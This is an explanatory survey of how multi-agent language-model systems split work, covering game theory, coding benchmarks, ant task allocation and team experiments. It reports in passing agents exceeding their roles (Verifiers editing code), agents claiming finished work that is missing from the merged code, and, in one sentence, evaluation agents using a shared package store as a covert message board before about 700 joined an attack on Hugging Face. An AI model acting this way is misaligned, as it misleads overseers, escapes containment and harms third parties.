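| Model | Plain | Persona | Persona and thinking about others |
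|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 14% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 59% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% |
| Qwen3 235B | 51% | 71% | 58% |

Groups with personas succeeded more often for all four models. Groups also told to think about others succeeded less often for three of them, though some of these differences are small enough to be chance. Among the GPT-4.1 groups, synergy predicted success only in combination with redundancy, the information that agents' guesses share. This fits the idea that a group needs both different contributions and a common direction.

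Qwen3 agents sometimes got stuck repeating the same reasoning. After learning that 8 was too low and 9 too high, an agent would reread the instructions looking for a whole number between them, without realising that the other agents' guesses had changed too. Riedl had to add a line telling agents to repeat their last guess if they kept reconsidering it. All five models are now old, and current ones may not have this problem.

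### When the task needs roles

Agents can learn roles in training without being told about them, but only if the task rewards having roles. In *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies*, Mao and Perrault (2026) trained models with 2 to 4 billion parameters to play three games. At each decision, an agent chose from a short list of actions, such as "clean dirt" or "eat apple". Each agent had its own adapter, a small set of trainable weights added to the shared model, and training rewarded every agent for the team's total score.

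In Cleanup, seven agents share an orchard and a river. Apples grow only while the river is clean enough, and cleaning earns nothing directly. After training, three agents ate apples, three cleaned the river and ate none, and one hardly moved. Nobody had told them to specialise, but their adapters started with different random weights, and training could then build on any small differences that helped the team.

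When all seven agents shared one adapter, the team averaged 0.1 apples, compared with 93 for agents with separate adapters. The score occasionally jumped during training, then dropped as all the agents cleaned or all of them ate. Mao and Perrault's sample prompt includes the agent's number, so the agents probably had usable labels, but the shared adapter didn't learn to connect those labels with different jobs.

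Separate adapters weren't enough either. When agents wrote out their actions freely instead of choosing from the menu, all seven ate apples. The researchers checked the exact split between cleaners and eaters in only one training run. Such roles are also built into particular agents, so a team of eaters from separately trained groups might have nobody to clean the river.

The layout of two Overcooked kitchens affected how trained pairs of cooks divided the work. In one kitchen, each cook could reach everything needed to make soup. The pair delivered 6.8 soups per game without handing anything over, and one cook did most of the work while the other waited on 72% of its turns. In the other kitchen, one cook had the ingredients and the other had the pots and the serving window. The pair learned to pass onions across the counter and delivered 7.6 soups per game, while either cook alone delivered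 none.

The second kitchen is good evidence of cooperation but weak evidence that agents can choose their own roles, because the layout left only one possible division of labor. Cleanup is a better test of role choice, since any agent could have cleaned or eaten.

A team can also divide its work usefully without scoring much higher. In the third game, apples stop growing on a patch once agents have eaten every apple there. Untrained agents with the menu destroyed all six patches by about step 200, while trained agents kept two or three alive to the end of the 400-step game. About two of the seven trained agents harvested while the rest waited. The trained team collected 98 apples on average, compared with 77 for the untrained team.

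### When assigned roles fail

Agents given roles in advance don't have to choose them, but the roles may be badly designed or the agents may not keep to them. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), by Mert Cemri and colleagues, catalogued failures in systems where developers had mostly set the roles. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), the catalogue covers 1,642 records of agents at work in seven systems. It sorts their failures into 14 kinds under three headings: faulty system design, agents working at cross purposes, and poor checking of results.

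*Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that an early version of Cemri and colleagues' study, based on about 200 records, attributed 42% of failures to design, 37% to agents working at cross purposes and 21% to checking. The figures have since changed between revisions. Cemri and colleagues concluded that better models wouldn't be enough, because even capable members can fail badly in a flawed organisation.

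Disobeying a role, one of the failures in the catalogue, may be fairly rare. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the catalogue to its own agents and found a rate of 1.5% for this failure, compared with 11.8% for ignoring task instructions and 9.1% for approving faulty work.

*TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that agents tried to do one another's work more often when only prompts set their roles. Each team had a Planner that reads the full requirements, an Executor that changes the files, and a Verifier that approves or rejects the result. In some runs, only the prompts set these roles. In others, the operating system also blocked each agent from the others' work. Both kinds of team passed about equally often, but Verifiers tried to edit the Executor's code 256 times with prompts alone and 72 times when the operating system also enforced the roles. A good final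 score therefore doesn't show that agents kept to their roles.

Verifiers were also poor at their own job, approving 49% of the failing submissions on which they gave a verdict. Some just repeated the Executor's claim that it had finished. In tests with Gemini-3 Flash, removing the Verifier raised the average partial score by 5.5 points.

By contrast, a reanalysis in *Global Coherence* (2026) found that removing the Verifier lowered the share of tasks that teams passed completely by 11 to 12 percentage points across six models and 28 tasks. Complete passes are a different measure from partial credit, and some of the drop may come from the default grader, which also requires a sign-off that is the Verifier's job. Once *Global Coherence* stopped counting missing sign-offs as failures, full teams passed 36.0% of tasks and single agents with all the information passed 31.1%, a difference that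 could be due to chance.

Kim and colleagues found that teams helped most on tasks where a single agent did badly. Teams scored 15.7 points higher than the single agent on the fifth of tasks where it scored lowest, but 7 to 10 points lower on the easiest three fifths. Part of this pattern would appear even if teams had no advantage on any task, because sorting tasks by the single agent's scores puts its unlucky runs at the bottom and its lucky ones at the top. The teams' scores would therefore tend to look better by comparison on the tasks ranked hardest and worse on those ranked easiest.

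The researchers also put people into the same three roles. People working with agents often slipped into approving quickly, much as the AI Verifiers did. All-human teams worked harder to get missing information from one another.

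## Messages: what talking first can settle

When two agents can't work out who does what from a label or the layout of a task, they can try telling each other. In the two-job game, A could write "I'll do the code" before either agent starts. This is cheap talk, because A loses nothing by sending the message and is still free to write the tests.

Whether B should believe A depends on whether A has a reason to lie. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) illustrates this with Sally, who knows her own ability, and an employer who doesn't. The employer has a demanding job and an undemanding one to fill. If Sally would be happier in the job that suits her ability, she has no reason to lie, and the employer can take her word. If she wants the demanding job whatever her ability, perhaps because it pays better, she will claim high ability either way, so the employer learns nothing from the claim.

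The same test applies to an agent's announcement of what it will do. If A plans to write the code, it benefits from telling B, because B will then write the tests. If A plans to write the tests, misleading B would only lead both of them to write tests. Charness calls such a message self-signaling, because the sender benefits from getting it across if and only if it is true. This is always the case when two agents share a score and need to split the jobs.

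A believable message can still have no effect. There is always also a "babbling equilibrium", in which B ignores whatever A writes and A, knowing this, writes whatever it likes. Farrell and Rabin find this absurd for people who share a language, since listeners start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask whether the speaker has a reason to mislead them. Language models have learned the same usual meanings, so any two models should interpret "I'll do the code" the same way. The light in Cat and Dog had no usual meaning, so Alice and Bob could each interpret it differently.

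### Two firms and one market

One message from A would settle the two-job game, but two agents that are alike may both speak at once. *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* (Farrell, 1987) studies this problem with firms considering a market that has room for only one. Suppose two firms each announce "in" or "out" before deciding whether to enter. If the announcements differ, both firms do what they said. If the announcements match, the firms still don't know which of them should enter, so they have to announce again or decide without further talk.

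Two identical agents in the two-job game would choose their announcements by coin toss. In a single round, the announcements differ half the time, which settles the jobs. Otherwise, the agents toss again to choose what they actually do, and this succeeds half the time, so the overall success rate is 75%. With k rounds, the agents fail only if their announcements match in every round and they then choose the same job, so the chance of failure is 1/2ᵏ⁺¹.

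Firms have a harder time coordinating because each would rather be the one that enters. Suppose the entrant gets 2, the other firm gets 1, and each gets 0 if both enter or both stay out.

| Rounds of announcements | Chance of a split in the two-job game | Chance that exactly one firm enters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 44.4% |
| 1 | 75% | 62.2% |
| 2 | 87.5% | 66.4% |
| 3 | 93.8% | 66.7% |
| 10 | 99.95% | 66.7% |

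Without talk, each firm enters with probability 2/3, which leaves the other indifferent between entering and staying out, and exactly one enters 4/9 of the time. With one round of talk, each says "in" with probability 4/5. The announcements differ 32% of the time, and the firms then follow them. In the remaining 68%, the firms act as they would without talk, so exactly one enters 62.2% of the time overall. If a second round will follow, a clash in the first does less harm, so each firm opens with "in" with probability 16/17. As the number of rounds grows, both firms claim the market in nearly all the early rounds, and the probability that exactly one enters never exceeds two thirds.

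Farrell concludes that cheap talk gives only partial coordination if there is even a small conflict. Coordination fails less often when the conflict is smaller, though. If the entrant got 1.1 instead of 2, enough rounds of talk would bring the success rate close to 95%.

The model also works only if the firm that stays out gains from the other's entry. Rasmusen (2001), in *Notes on Item 30*, calls this a special assumption. It might hold if the two firms also compete in a second market and entering the first raises the entrant's costs in the second. A firm that gained nothing by staying out would have no reason to say "out". Agents with a shared score always meet this condition, because each gains when the other takes the missing job.

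Each round of announcements has the same effect as one more random bit in Patil and colleagues' theorem, so agents that send each other long random numbers need only one round. Without randomness or a visible difference, identical agents cannot settle on different roles by talking, just as Angluin's machines could not.

### One speaker or two

If only A can send a message in the two-job game, announcements can't clash. A claims a job, B takes the other one, and they succeed every time. This is also why one message from an agreed speaker was worth more than two simultaneous announcements in the skill game.

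Experiments with people support this. In *Communication in the Battle of the Sexes Game*, Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1989) had pairs play a game in which both players wanted to coordinate but, like the two firms, each preferred a different way of doing it. Some pairs couldn't communicate. In others, either one player could announce a planned action, or both players announced one, once or three times. All three kinds of communication helped. One-way messages worked best, probably because no second message could contradict the first. Two-way messages led to more conflict, but three rounds of them worked better than one, which is consistent with the arithmetic.

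Having only one player speak can still be an advantage when each player knows something the other doesn't. In Cabrales, Drouvelis and colleagues (2025), *Communicating in a Coordination Game with Private Information*, players of a similar game could report their private information before playing. About 80% of the reports were truthful, and players earned more when only one of them reported.

The result can reverse when agents need to make the same choice rather than different ones. Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1992) also tested games in which one outcome was best for both players. In one type of game, two-way messages always led to that outcome and one-way messages didn't. This makes sense if the best choice is risky to make alone. When only A says "I'll do it", A still doesn't know whether B will join in, but when both say it, each has heard that the other plans to. If the agents needed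 to split roles instead, the same two messages would mean that both planned to take the same role.

To take different jobs, then, two agents need either a single speaker or a way to handle identical claims. With a rule such as "if we both claim the same job, agent 1 keeps it", one round of simultaneous announcements works every time, provided both agents know the rule and their numbers.

### When confirmation never ends

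Even when only one agent speaks, its message may not arrive. In 1989 the economist Ariel Rubinstein showed how much trouble this can cause in theory, using what he called the electronic mail game.

Suppose two agents, A and B, normally use an old file format, but sometimes a fault makes the new format the right choice. Only A can see the fault, which occurs less than half the time. Each agent gets 1 if both use the right format. An agent that switches to the new format alone loses 2, and the other gets 0. Both also get 0 if they agree on the wrong format. When there is a fault, A's computer automatically notifies B's. Each computer then automatically confirms every message it receives. Each message has a 1% chance of getting lost, which ends the exchange.

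The fault never becomes common knowledge, because the sender of the last message can't tell whether it arrived. Rubinstein proved that if A keeps the old format whenever there is no fault, then in the only equilibrium both agents always keep it, even after a hundred messages have got through.

The proof starts with the shortest exchange. If B hears nothing, there is probably no fault, so B keeps the old format. Suppose A has sent its notice and received no confirmation. Either the notice was lost (a probability of 1%) or B's confirmation was (0.99%). The first is slightly more likely, at 50.25%, and in that case B won't switch. Switching would earn A at most 0.4975 × 1 − 0.5025 × 2, or about −0.51, while staying earns at least 0, so A stays. B faces the same odds when it has confirmed once and heard nothing more. It knows that A stays if no confirmation arrives, so B stays too. The same argument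 extends to exchanges of any length.

Agents that share a score can avoid this problem. In Rubinstein's game, only an agent that switches alone loses, so holding back is safe. Suppose instead that the whole team loses 2 after a mismatch, whoever switched. If B switches whenever it gets a notice and A receives no confirmation, A's expected score is −0.51 if it switches and about −1 if it holds back, so it should switch. The team then handles 99% of faults correctly without common knowledge of any of them.

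The two-job game is easier still, because A only has to believe that B is more likely than not to write the tests. If A's claim arrives 99% of the time, and B tosses a coin when it hears nothing, they split the jobs 99.5% of the time with one message and no reply. A confirmation from B is still useful, because A can repeat its claim if it doesn't get one, but A doesn't need to acknowledge the confirmation.

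### Coding agents that talk

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can use such a channel in practice. Its 652 tasks are built from 12 open-source libraries. In each task, two agents start with the same code and add one feature each, working on separate copies. An average feature changes about 52 lines. Each agent sees only the description of its own feature, but it can message its partner at any time, and the message appears in the partner's prompt at the next step. The pair succeeds if the merged code passes the tests for both features.

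The researchers assigned the features, so for most of the work these agents were at the fourth level of instruction, though they were free to divide the features differently and occasionally did. Nobody assigned the code where the features overlap. In 77% of the tasks, the reference solutions for the two features conflict. In one task, both features change how a program saves images, one to make them editable and the other to add backups. The agents have to decide who edits which lines, which is a splitting problem, and agree on compatible function names, parameters and default values, which is closer to a matching problem.

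Pairs running on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25% of the tasks, roughly half the rate of one agent building both features. In a smaller trial with 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four, though larger groups presumably also had more features to get right.

Agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on communication. For most models, this significantly reduced merge conflicts, in which both agents had changed the same part of the code in ways that Git, a standard tool for managing code, couldn't combine. But messages didn't significantly raise any model's success rate. Khatua and colleagues suggest that the agents used messages to agree on where each would edit, but not on what the code should do. One pair carefully kept to separate lines but failed because they had never discussed the values their code should use.

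Early and specific messages worked best. Conflicts occurred in 29.4% of runs that opened with a plan and 51.5% of those that didn't, and the difference was significant in seven of eight difficulty bands. Agents also mentioned line numbers more often in successful runs, 32.6 times compared with 22.5 in unsuccessful ones. Runs with more questions also had more conflicts, probably because agents already in trouble had more to ask.

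The researchers also read through 50 failed runs and sorted the causes into three kinds:

| Kind of failure | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation: an agent hears its partner's plan but works as if the partner won't carry it out | 42% | B says where it will add a set of global filters, and A writes its code as if they won't exist |
| Commitment: an agent doesn't do what it promised | 32% | An agent promises a check at lines 100 to 104 and reports it finished, but the merged code doesn't contain it |
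| Communication: the agents never exchange what they need to know | 26% | A asks "Which approach would you prefer?" and gets no answer |

*AECP* (2026) points out that in the first two kinds of failure, the agents communicated but then acted inconsistently with what they had said or heard. Together, these kinds account for about three quarters of the failures. The agents in these runs understood each other well enough, but their messages had as little effect on their actions as they would in a babbling equilibrium.

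Khatua and colleagues suspect that training is partly to blame. Developers train models to be cautious about claims they can't check, which is sensible when a user may be trying to mislead them. An agent working on a separate copy of the code can't check what its partner reports having done, so it must either trust that report or ignore it.

A few pairs did divide the shared code well without any prompting. Some divided it by task, others by file or line range. In other pairs, one agent described two complete plans, each specifying what both agents would do, and its partner only had to pick one. All of these agreements were precise. In the successful splits, both agents also acknowledged the division, so neither relied on a claim that its partner might have missed. The researchers describe such runs as rare but don't count them, so the runs show that these models could reach such agreements,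 but not how often.

Two workers who can only talk to each other can do these tasks. In the version of the study for an October 2026 conference, Khatua and colleagues report that pairs of human developers solved nine out of ten tasks, while agents under the same constraints solved three out of ten. Even when each agent could write its own feature alone, the best models failed about half the time when they worked together.

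### Newer models with the same channel

Models newer than GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 have had similar trouble when they can communicate only through messages. In May 2026, CooperBench (2026) reported that pairs of GPT-5.5 agents that couldn't see each other's code passed 27% of a sample of about 50 tasks, while a single agent passed 51%.

Pairs did better when they could also share code through Git. On the full benchmark, CooperBench found that these pairs passed 51% of tasks, compared with 56% for one agent. In 32% of cases, both agents ended up with identical code, which the project attributes to agents copying each other until only one feature was left. Teams with an assigned leader, a task list and shared notes passed 61%. Without their formal commands for making and answering requests, they passed 62%, so a stricter message format seems to add little.

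*Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests rules that agents can't simply forget. The agents propose rules after something goes wrong, such as requiring a review whenever anyone changes a shared interface, and the software applies the approved rules to later work. On 47 CooperBench tasks with Claude Opus 4.6, ordinary pairs passed 13, a single agent passed 26 and pairs using this system passed 28. The lead over ordinary pairs is large, but the lead over the single agent is too small to mean much. On the full benchmark, the system passed 371 of the 469 tasks left after the researchers excluded 183 as broken. If the excluded tasks really can't be passed, including them lowered the earlier scores of single agents as well as pairs.

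*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, November 2026) presents a test that separates two kinds of overlap. In complementary tasks, the agents' code has to fit together, as when one agent writes a function and the other writes code that uses its output. In contradictory tasks, both agents need to change the same code. For example, one developer might want a list sorted ignoring capitalization while another wants an option for descending order, and both changes affect the same instruction. A single solution can satisfy both requests, but merging two solutions written separately fails.

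Each agent had its own assigned request, and nobody had assigned the shared code. These are the success rates for Claude Opus 4.8, which newer models have since overtaken:

| Setting | Contradictory | Complementary |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% |
| Two agents, neither told about the other | 16% | 57% |
| Two agents, each told that the other exists | 26% | 60% |
| Two agents that can exchange messages | 20% | 63% |
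| The same, told to announce and reconcile each change | 22% | 71% |
| Two agents that can exchange messages and know each other's requests | 56% | 83% |

Most of the differences between the four middle rows could be due to chance. Giving each agent its own inbox raised the scores for announcing and reconciling changes to 32% and 77%, still well below one agent's score on the contradictory tasks. The result was clearer across six combinations of open-weight models and coding tools. Agents that could exchange messages succeeded on average at 24% of contradictory tasks and 66% of complementary ones, compared with 19% and 58% for agents that only knew about each other. Messages therefore helped somewhat more with making code fit together than with deciding who should change it.

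In 88% of conversations about contradictory tasks, the agents discussed the piece of code at issue, and in 59% they reached a concrete agreement. But recipients left about a third of the messages unread and read only 21% to 23% before making their first edit, because they mainly checked for messages at the beginning and end of their work. Some pairs agreed on a correct design and still failed because each left the merging to the other or both avoided the contested code, which is the same collision as in the two-job game.

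In the last row of the table, the agents knew each other's requests and were told to solve both together. They now named an owner for the contested code in 85% of conversations about contradictory tasks, and the share of runs with a conflict fell from 67% to 18%. Runs with a named owner succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 29% for the rest. Some of that difference may reflect easier tasks, since the agents decided whether to name an owner. In 15% of conversations, one agent did all the work and the other withdrew, which avoids conflicts but leaves one agent idle.

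### From words to a division of labour

A claim has to be specific enough for the partner to work out what is left. If A says "I'll work on saving images," B doesn't know which lines to avoid or what to call. "I'll rewrite the save function, and you add the backup by calling it after each save" divides the editing and specifies where the two pieces of code connect.

Agents also need to know which of them should take a task when two claim it, and they don't learn this by talking more often. In de Carvalho Silva and Macharet (2025), *Can LLM Agents Solve Collaborative Tasks?*, agents in a simulated building had to bring supplies to victims. They knew the goal and the map but weren't assigned victims, and they had to broadcast a message after every action. In one test, each of two agents carried exactly what one of two victims needed. Half of the models, all fairly small, failed to help both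 victims, and the others took 1.2 to 2.5 times as many steps as a simple program. One model's agents were in the same room seven times, compared with once for the program's agents. The program's agents exchanged no messages, and each left a victim to any closer agent that could fully help.

The partner also has to read the claim before acting on its own plan. Suppose A claims a job in the two-job game, and B reads the message in time with probability r and otherwise picks a job by tossing a coin. They split the jobs with probability (1 + r)/2. If r were 22%, about the share of messages that Mediratta and colleagues' agents read before their first edit, A's clear claim would raise the success rate only from 50% to 61%. Real coding agents can still change course after a first edit, so the loss is probably smaller for them. An agent can avoid the loss altogether by waiting for confirmation before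 starting, though this takes some time.

Finally, the agents have to do what they agreed. If each keeps to an agreed split only 90% of the time, they succeed 82% of the time, however long they talked beforehand. That is the same rate as with a salient assignment. Agents that always keep their word do better, succeeding 87.5% of the time after two rounds of simultaneous announcements.

Du and colleagues measured how much it helps to enforce an agreement instead of only writing it down. They gave new teams of agents the rules that earlier teams had developed while working on other software. The new teams' code behaved correctly in 25.4% of cases without the rules, 34.6% when the teams could read them, and 41.2% when software also enforced them.

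## Acting in turn and leaving traces: order and shared records

Agents don't need to announce a plan if one of them acts first and the other can see what it did. In the two-job game, both can follow the rule "write the code unless someone has already taken it". A takes the code, B sees this and takes the tests, and they score 1 every time, even if they are identical and never choose at random. Acting in turn works just as well in matching problems, since B can copy A's choice.

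In the skill game, B can take whichever job A leaves, without knowing A's skill. The team earns 2.5 on average, as much as when A announces its skill. A also can't go back on work it has already done.

A bad order can still lead to a poor division of labour. In the earlier example where A is the better programmer, the team gets 0.6 instead of 1 if B goes first and takes the code. B would have to know about A's skill to leave the code for A.

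Acting in turn also takes time. B waits only a few seconds if it just has to see which job A has claimed. But if each agent has to see the previous one's finished work, ten agents with an hour's work each need ten hours instead of one. The agents also need an order, and setting one is itself a splitting problem. A developer can number the agents, the agents can each announce a random number and act in order of those numbers, or a computer can handle their requests one at a time.

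### A fixed order with a free choice of role

Dochkina compared acting in turn with three alternatives, as part of a study with more than 25,000 runs, eight models and groups of 4 to 256 agents. The tasks were invented workplace problems, such as reviewing a system's security or resolving a dispute over resources between a chief executive, a finance chief and the lawyers.

| Procedure | What an agent sees before it starts | 8 agents, GPT-4.1-mini | 16 agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
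|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order | The finished work of every agent before it | 0.724 | 0.875 |
| Central assignment | The role that a coordinating agent gives it | 0.640 | 0.767 |
| Announced intentions | The role each agent intends to take, all announced at once | 0.510 | not reported |
| Full autonomy | The roles agents took on earlier tasks | 0.503 | not reported |

The fixed order did 44% better than full autonomy in the first set of runs and 14% better than central assignment in the second. The first set included harder tasks, so the two columns aren't comparable. Announcing intentions barely helped. With eight agents announcing at once, several could name the same role, and any of them could then take a different role from the one it had announced.

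These scores come from a separate language model that rated each answer from 1 to 4 on four criteria:

score = (accuracy + completeness + coherence + readiness for use) / 16

The lowest rating is 1 out of 4, which gives a score of 0.25 and makes the percentages hard to interpret. The average rating was 2.0 under full autonomy and 2.9 in a fixed order, an improvement of 44%. If the lowest rating counted as 0, the improvement would be 87%. In the comparison with central assignment, the gap is smaller, with 3.1 for central assignment and 3.5 for the fixed order. No people checked the ratings, and Dochkina warns that AI judges may favour long answers.

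The comparison with central assignment also changes two things at once. Agents in a fixed order chose their own roles and read the finished work of those before them. Agents with assigned roles all worked at the same time, so they had no finished work to read. The 14% could therefore come entirely from reading earlier work. An experimenter could test this by having a coordinator assign the roles and then letting the agents work one after another.

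The fixed order is a procedure, the third level of instruction, and it solves much of the problem for the agents. The experimenter has already distinguished the agents by their place in the order, and each agent only has to notice what is missing. The fully autonomous agents had no such difference between them, and Dochkina attributes their poor results to duplicated roles.

Dochkina also concludes that weaker models need fixed roles. In groups of eight, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.594 when the agents organised themselves freely and 0.574 with fixed roles, while GLM-5, an open-weight model, scored 0.519 when organising freely and 0.574 with fixed roles. But this compares only one model on each side of the supposed threshold, and GLM-5 still did 12% better in a fixed order than under central assignment. GPT-4.1-mini, another fairly weak model, also did best in a fixed order. A weak model may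 therefore manage without assigned roles if it can see what others have finished.

In a separate test on the easiest tasks, quality stayed the same as groups grew from 64 to 256 agents. Scores were already above 0.95, and about 45% of the agents in the largest groups did nothing. When agents act in a fixed order, waiting time grows in proportion to group size, so Dochkina proposes letting them work in batches, with each batch able to see all the work finished by earlier ones. This would save time, but agents in the same batch couldn't see one another's work and could collide again.

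### Coordinating through traces

A group can do without a fixed order if each agent can see, whenever it starts, what the others have left behind. Biologists call this stigmergy, or coordination through the traces that actions leave in a shared environment. They first described it in termites, which respond to the state of the half-built nest. Coding agents might coordinate in the same way by responding to the finished functions and failing tests in a repository. Unlike a message, which helps only those who receive and remember it, a written object stays available to agents that arrive later. *TerraLingua* (2026) illustrates this advantage with a simulation in which agents make objects that others can read and alter.

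Agents can use traces without knowing that anyone else exists. Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, gave four agents short arithmetic problems and a place to store notes. The prompt presented this place as part of each agent's own workspace, but all four shared it. Two of the agents each had half of one problem. In one run, the first could work out that the digits of 861298 add up to 34, and the second that the digits of 659838 add up to 39, but both had to report the product of the two sums. Each saved its sum, looked again, found the other's and submitted 1326.

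With a shared store, both agents got the right answer in 49 of 50 runs in one version of the experiment and 47 of 50 in an independently built version. With private stores, they never did. Success also depended on agents checking the store a second time, which the prompt told them to do with the words "check your workspace again before submitting". Without those words, the number of runs in which GPT-6 Astra agents read anything written by another agent fell from 50 of 50 to 1 of 50, because they looked at the store while it was still empty and never went back.

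The names of the notes mattered too. The two agents who each had half of a problem named their notes C_A and C_B, after the symbols in the task, so each knew where to find the other's result. The other two agents had unrelated problems about number sequences, but both saved their answers as "eighth_term", so the second answer replaced the first. Choosing names in the same way helped with the matching problem of finding each other's notes, but it hurt when the agents needed separate places to write.

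Developers can also create a shared record by accident. Abrahamsson and colleagues recount how, in July 2026, agents in supposedly isolated OpenAI evaluations turned a shared store of software packages into a message board. Investigators counted about 1,200 agents on it, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### How ants come to specialise

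Traces show agents what needs doing, but identical agents may all respond to the same trace. The biologists Bonabeau, Theraulaz and Deneubourg developed a model of how insects avoid this, which *A Shared Threshold Rule for Ants and Workers* sets out. Each job has a stimulus, s, such as the hunger signal of the larvae. Each worker has a threshold, θ, for each job, and takes up the job with probability

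T(s) = sⁿ / (sⁿ + θⁿ)

This is 1/2 when the stimulus equals the threshold, and a larger n makes the change around that point more abrupt. In each period, the stimulus grows by a fixed amount, δ, and falls in proportion to the share of workers doing the job:

s(next period) = s(now) + δ − α × (workers on the job / all workers)

Suppose two ants, A and B, have to feed larvae and clean the nest. A's threshold is 5 for feeding and 6 for cleaning, and B's thresholds are the reverse. Let n be so large that an ant starts a job exactly when the job's stimulus reaches the ant's threshold for it. With δ = 1 and α = 6, each period a job's stimulus rises by 1, and one ant working on the job removes 3.

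| Period | Feeding stimulus | Cleaning stimulus | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | rests | rests |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | rests | rests |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | feeds | cleans |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | rests | rests |

The cycle then repeats. Neither stimulus ever reaches 6, so A never cleans and B never feeds, although their thresholds differ by only 1. The division is also flexible, because if A stops working, the feeding stimulus rises to 6 and B does both tasks, cleaning in one period, feeding in the next and resting in the third.

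Two ants with a threshold of 5 for both jobs would not divide the work like this. If they also chose between jobs in the same way, they would both feed the larvae and then both clean the nest.

Small differences have this effect only if the response is abrupt. At a stimulus of 5, an ant with a threshold of 5 takes up the job half the time. An ant with a threshold of 6 does so 41% of the time if n is 2, but only 2.5% if n is 20.

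The model explains how differences between workers can lead to a division of labour, but not where those differences come from. The original version assumed two groups of workers from the start, according to *Evolution of self-organized division of labor in a response threshold model*. Later versions let thresholds change with experience, and one showed that workers can specialise for a while without any thresholds if the jobs are in different places. *Response thresholds alone cannot explain empirical patterns of division of labor* compared the model with experiments on insect colonies that mixed workers of different genotypes, ages or body types, and concluded that the results needed a further explanation.

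Copies of a language model have no inherited thresholds, so any differences have to come from their contexts. An agent that has just worked on the parser, for example, may be quicker to pick up the next parser bug.

### Specialists in simulated worlds

In August 2026, Pal, Wang and Buehler introduced SwarmWorld, in which hundreds of initially identical agents build devices in a shared simulated world. According to Envisioning's *SwarmWorld* (2026), the agents see only what is near them, and they design the devices and write the programs that control them. The researchers then remove the agents, and a simulator tests whether the devices survive disturbances the agents had never seen.

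Nobody assigned roles, but some agents took on exploring while others took on building, maintaining or coordinating. Agents also changed roles as the society's technology matured. They mostly found devices to reuse by coming across them rather than by hearing about them from other agents.

Societies of agents sharing a world produced a broader and more resilient collection of devices than agents working alone, even compared with the best of many solitary attempts. Solitary agents remained competitive at producing the single best device. The researchers call this "a bounded form of swarm advantage" (quoted in Downes, 2026). The comparison measures the overall value of sharing a world, so it doesn't establish how much the specialists contributed. A society of generalists that copied one another's devices might have had some of the same advantage.

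*A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (2026) describes a much smaller team of four agents that specialised while playing a building and survival game. Their instructions let them decide how to share the work. The agents were also asked for reusable tools and notes in a shared memory, so they had slightly more guidance than the goal alone.

Nineteen minutes into the game, one agent warned the others about a quirk in how their software made items and explained how to avoid it. A function containing the fix appeared in 655 programs, and all four agents wrote some of them. The shared memory helped with matching here because every agent needed the same fix, whatever its role.

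### Forty-five agents looking for software flaws

Anthropic tested what a shared forum adds when agents search for security flaws. It gave 45 agents the same prompt, separate computers and a list of 15 open-source projects to search, and asked them to review one another's findings. Another agent decided which findings were valid and new. The prompt didn't assign projects or specialities, so these agents were close to the first level of instruction on how to divide the search. For comparison, Anthropic sent independent agents to search particular parts of the code.

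With the Mythos Preview model, the group with the forum found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, or about 10 per million, and the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million, or about 3 per million. But roughly half of the flaws the group found were outside the core directories where Anthropic had told the independent agents to look. In the core directories alone, the group found about 5 per million tokens, which Anthropic considers comparable to the independent agents' rate.

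The group found only 12 of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found, even though it used four times as many tokens and could look anywhere. Agents that choose where to search may neglect places that look unpromising, and assigning some agents to those places could help.

The agents built their own tools and came to specialise in particular kinds of flaw. Anthropic expects such specialisation to beat uncoordinated search eventually, but the experiment didn't separate the effect of specialising from the effect of being free to search elsewhere. Poor coordination also does little harm in a search for flaws. Two agents that find the same flaw waste some effort, but neither damages the other's work.

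### Merging work or avoiding each other

Agents building a single program can damage each other's work, as Anthropic found when it had groups of 10 to 80 agents build a fantasy game. Each group had 12 hours, a forum and a shared repository. Prompts that prescribed teams or a CEO made little difference, but the choice of model mattered a lot.

Agents added code by opening pull requests, which are proposals to merge changes into the main version. Anthropic counted how many of these the agents merged. It also measured code sharing, the proportion of the content in an agent's files that other agents had written, giving more weight to files where the agent had done more of the writing. Suppose an agent wrote 90 of the 100 lines in one file and 10 of the 100 lines in another. Other agents then wrote 0.1 of the first file and 0.9 of the second. Weighting these shares by 0.9 and 0.1 gives a score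 of 0.18.

| Model | Pull requests merged | Code sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Few, especially in large groups | Agents worked in the same files, but their changes often conflicted |
| Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview | Most | Low, because agents kept to their own files |
| Sonnet 5 | Most | Relatively high |

In groups of 80, Opus 4.6 agents opened 980 pull requests and closed few of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided conflicts by giving each file a clear owner. This divided the work but gave them little practice at making it fit together. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and merged most of their changes. Their games were still bad, so a high merge rate is evidence that agents can combine their work but not that the result is good.

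### Claiming tasks in a shared file

Agents can avoid many conflicts by recording what they are about to do. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how 16 Claude agents wrote a compiler. Before starting a task, an agent created a file named after it, such as "parse_if_statement", in a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, Git accepted only the first claim, so the second agent had to pick another task. When an agent finished, it merged its changes and deleted the file.

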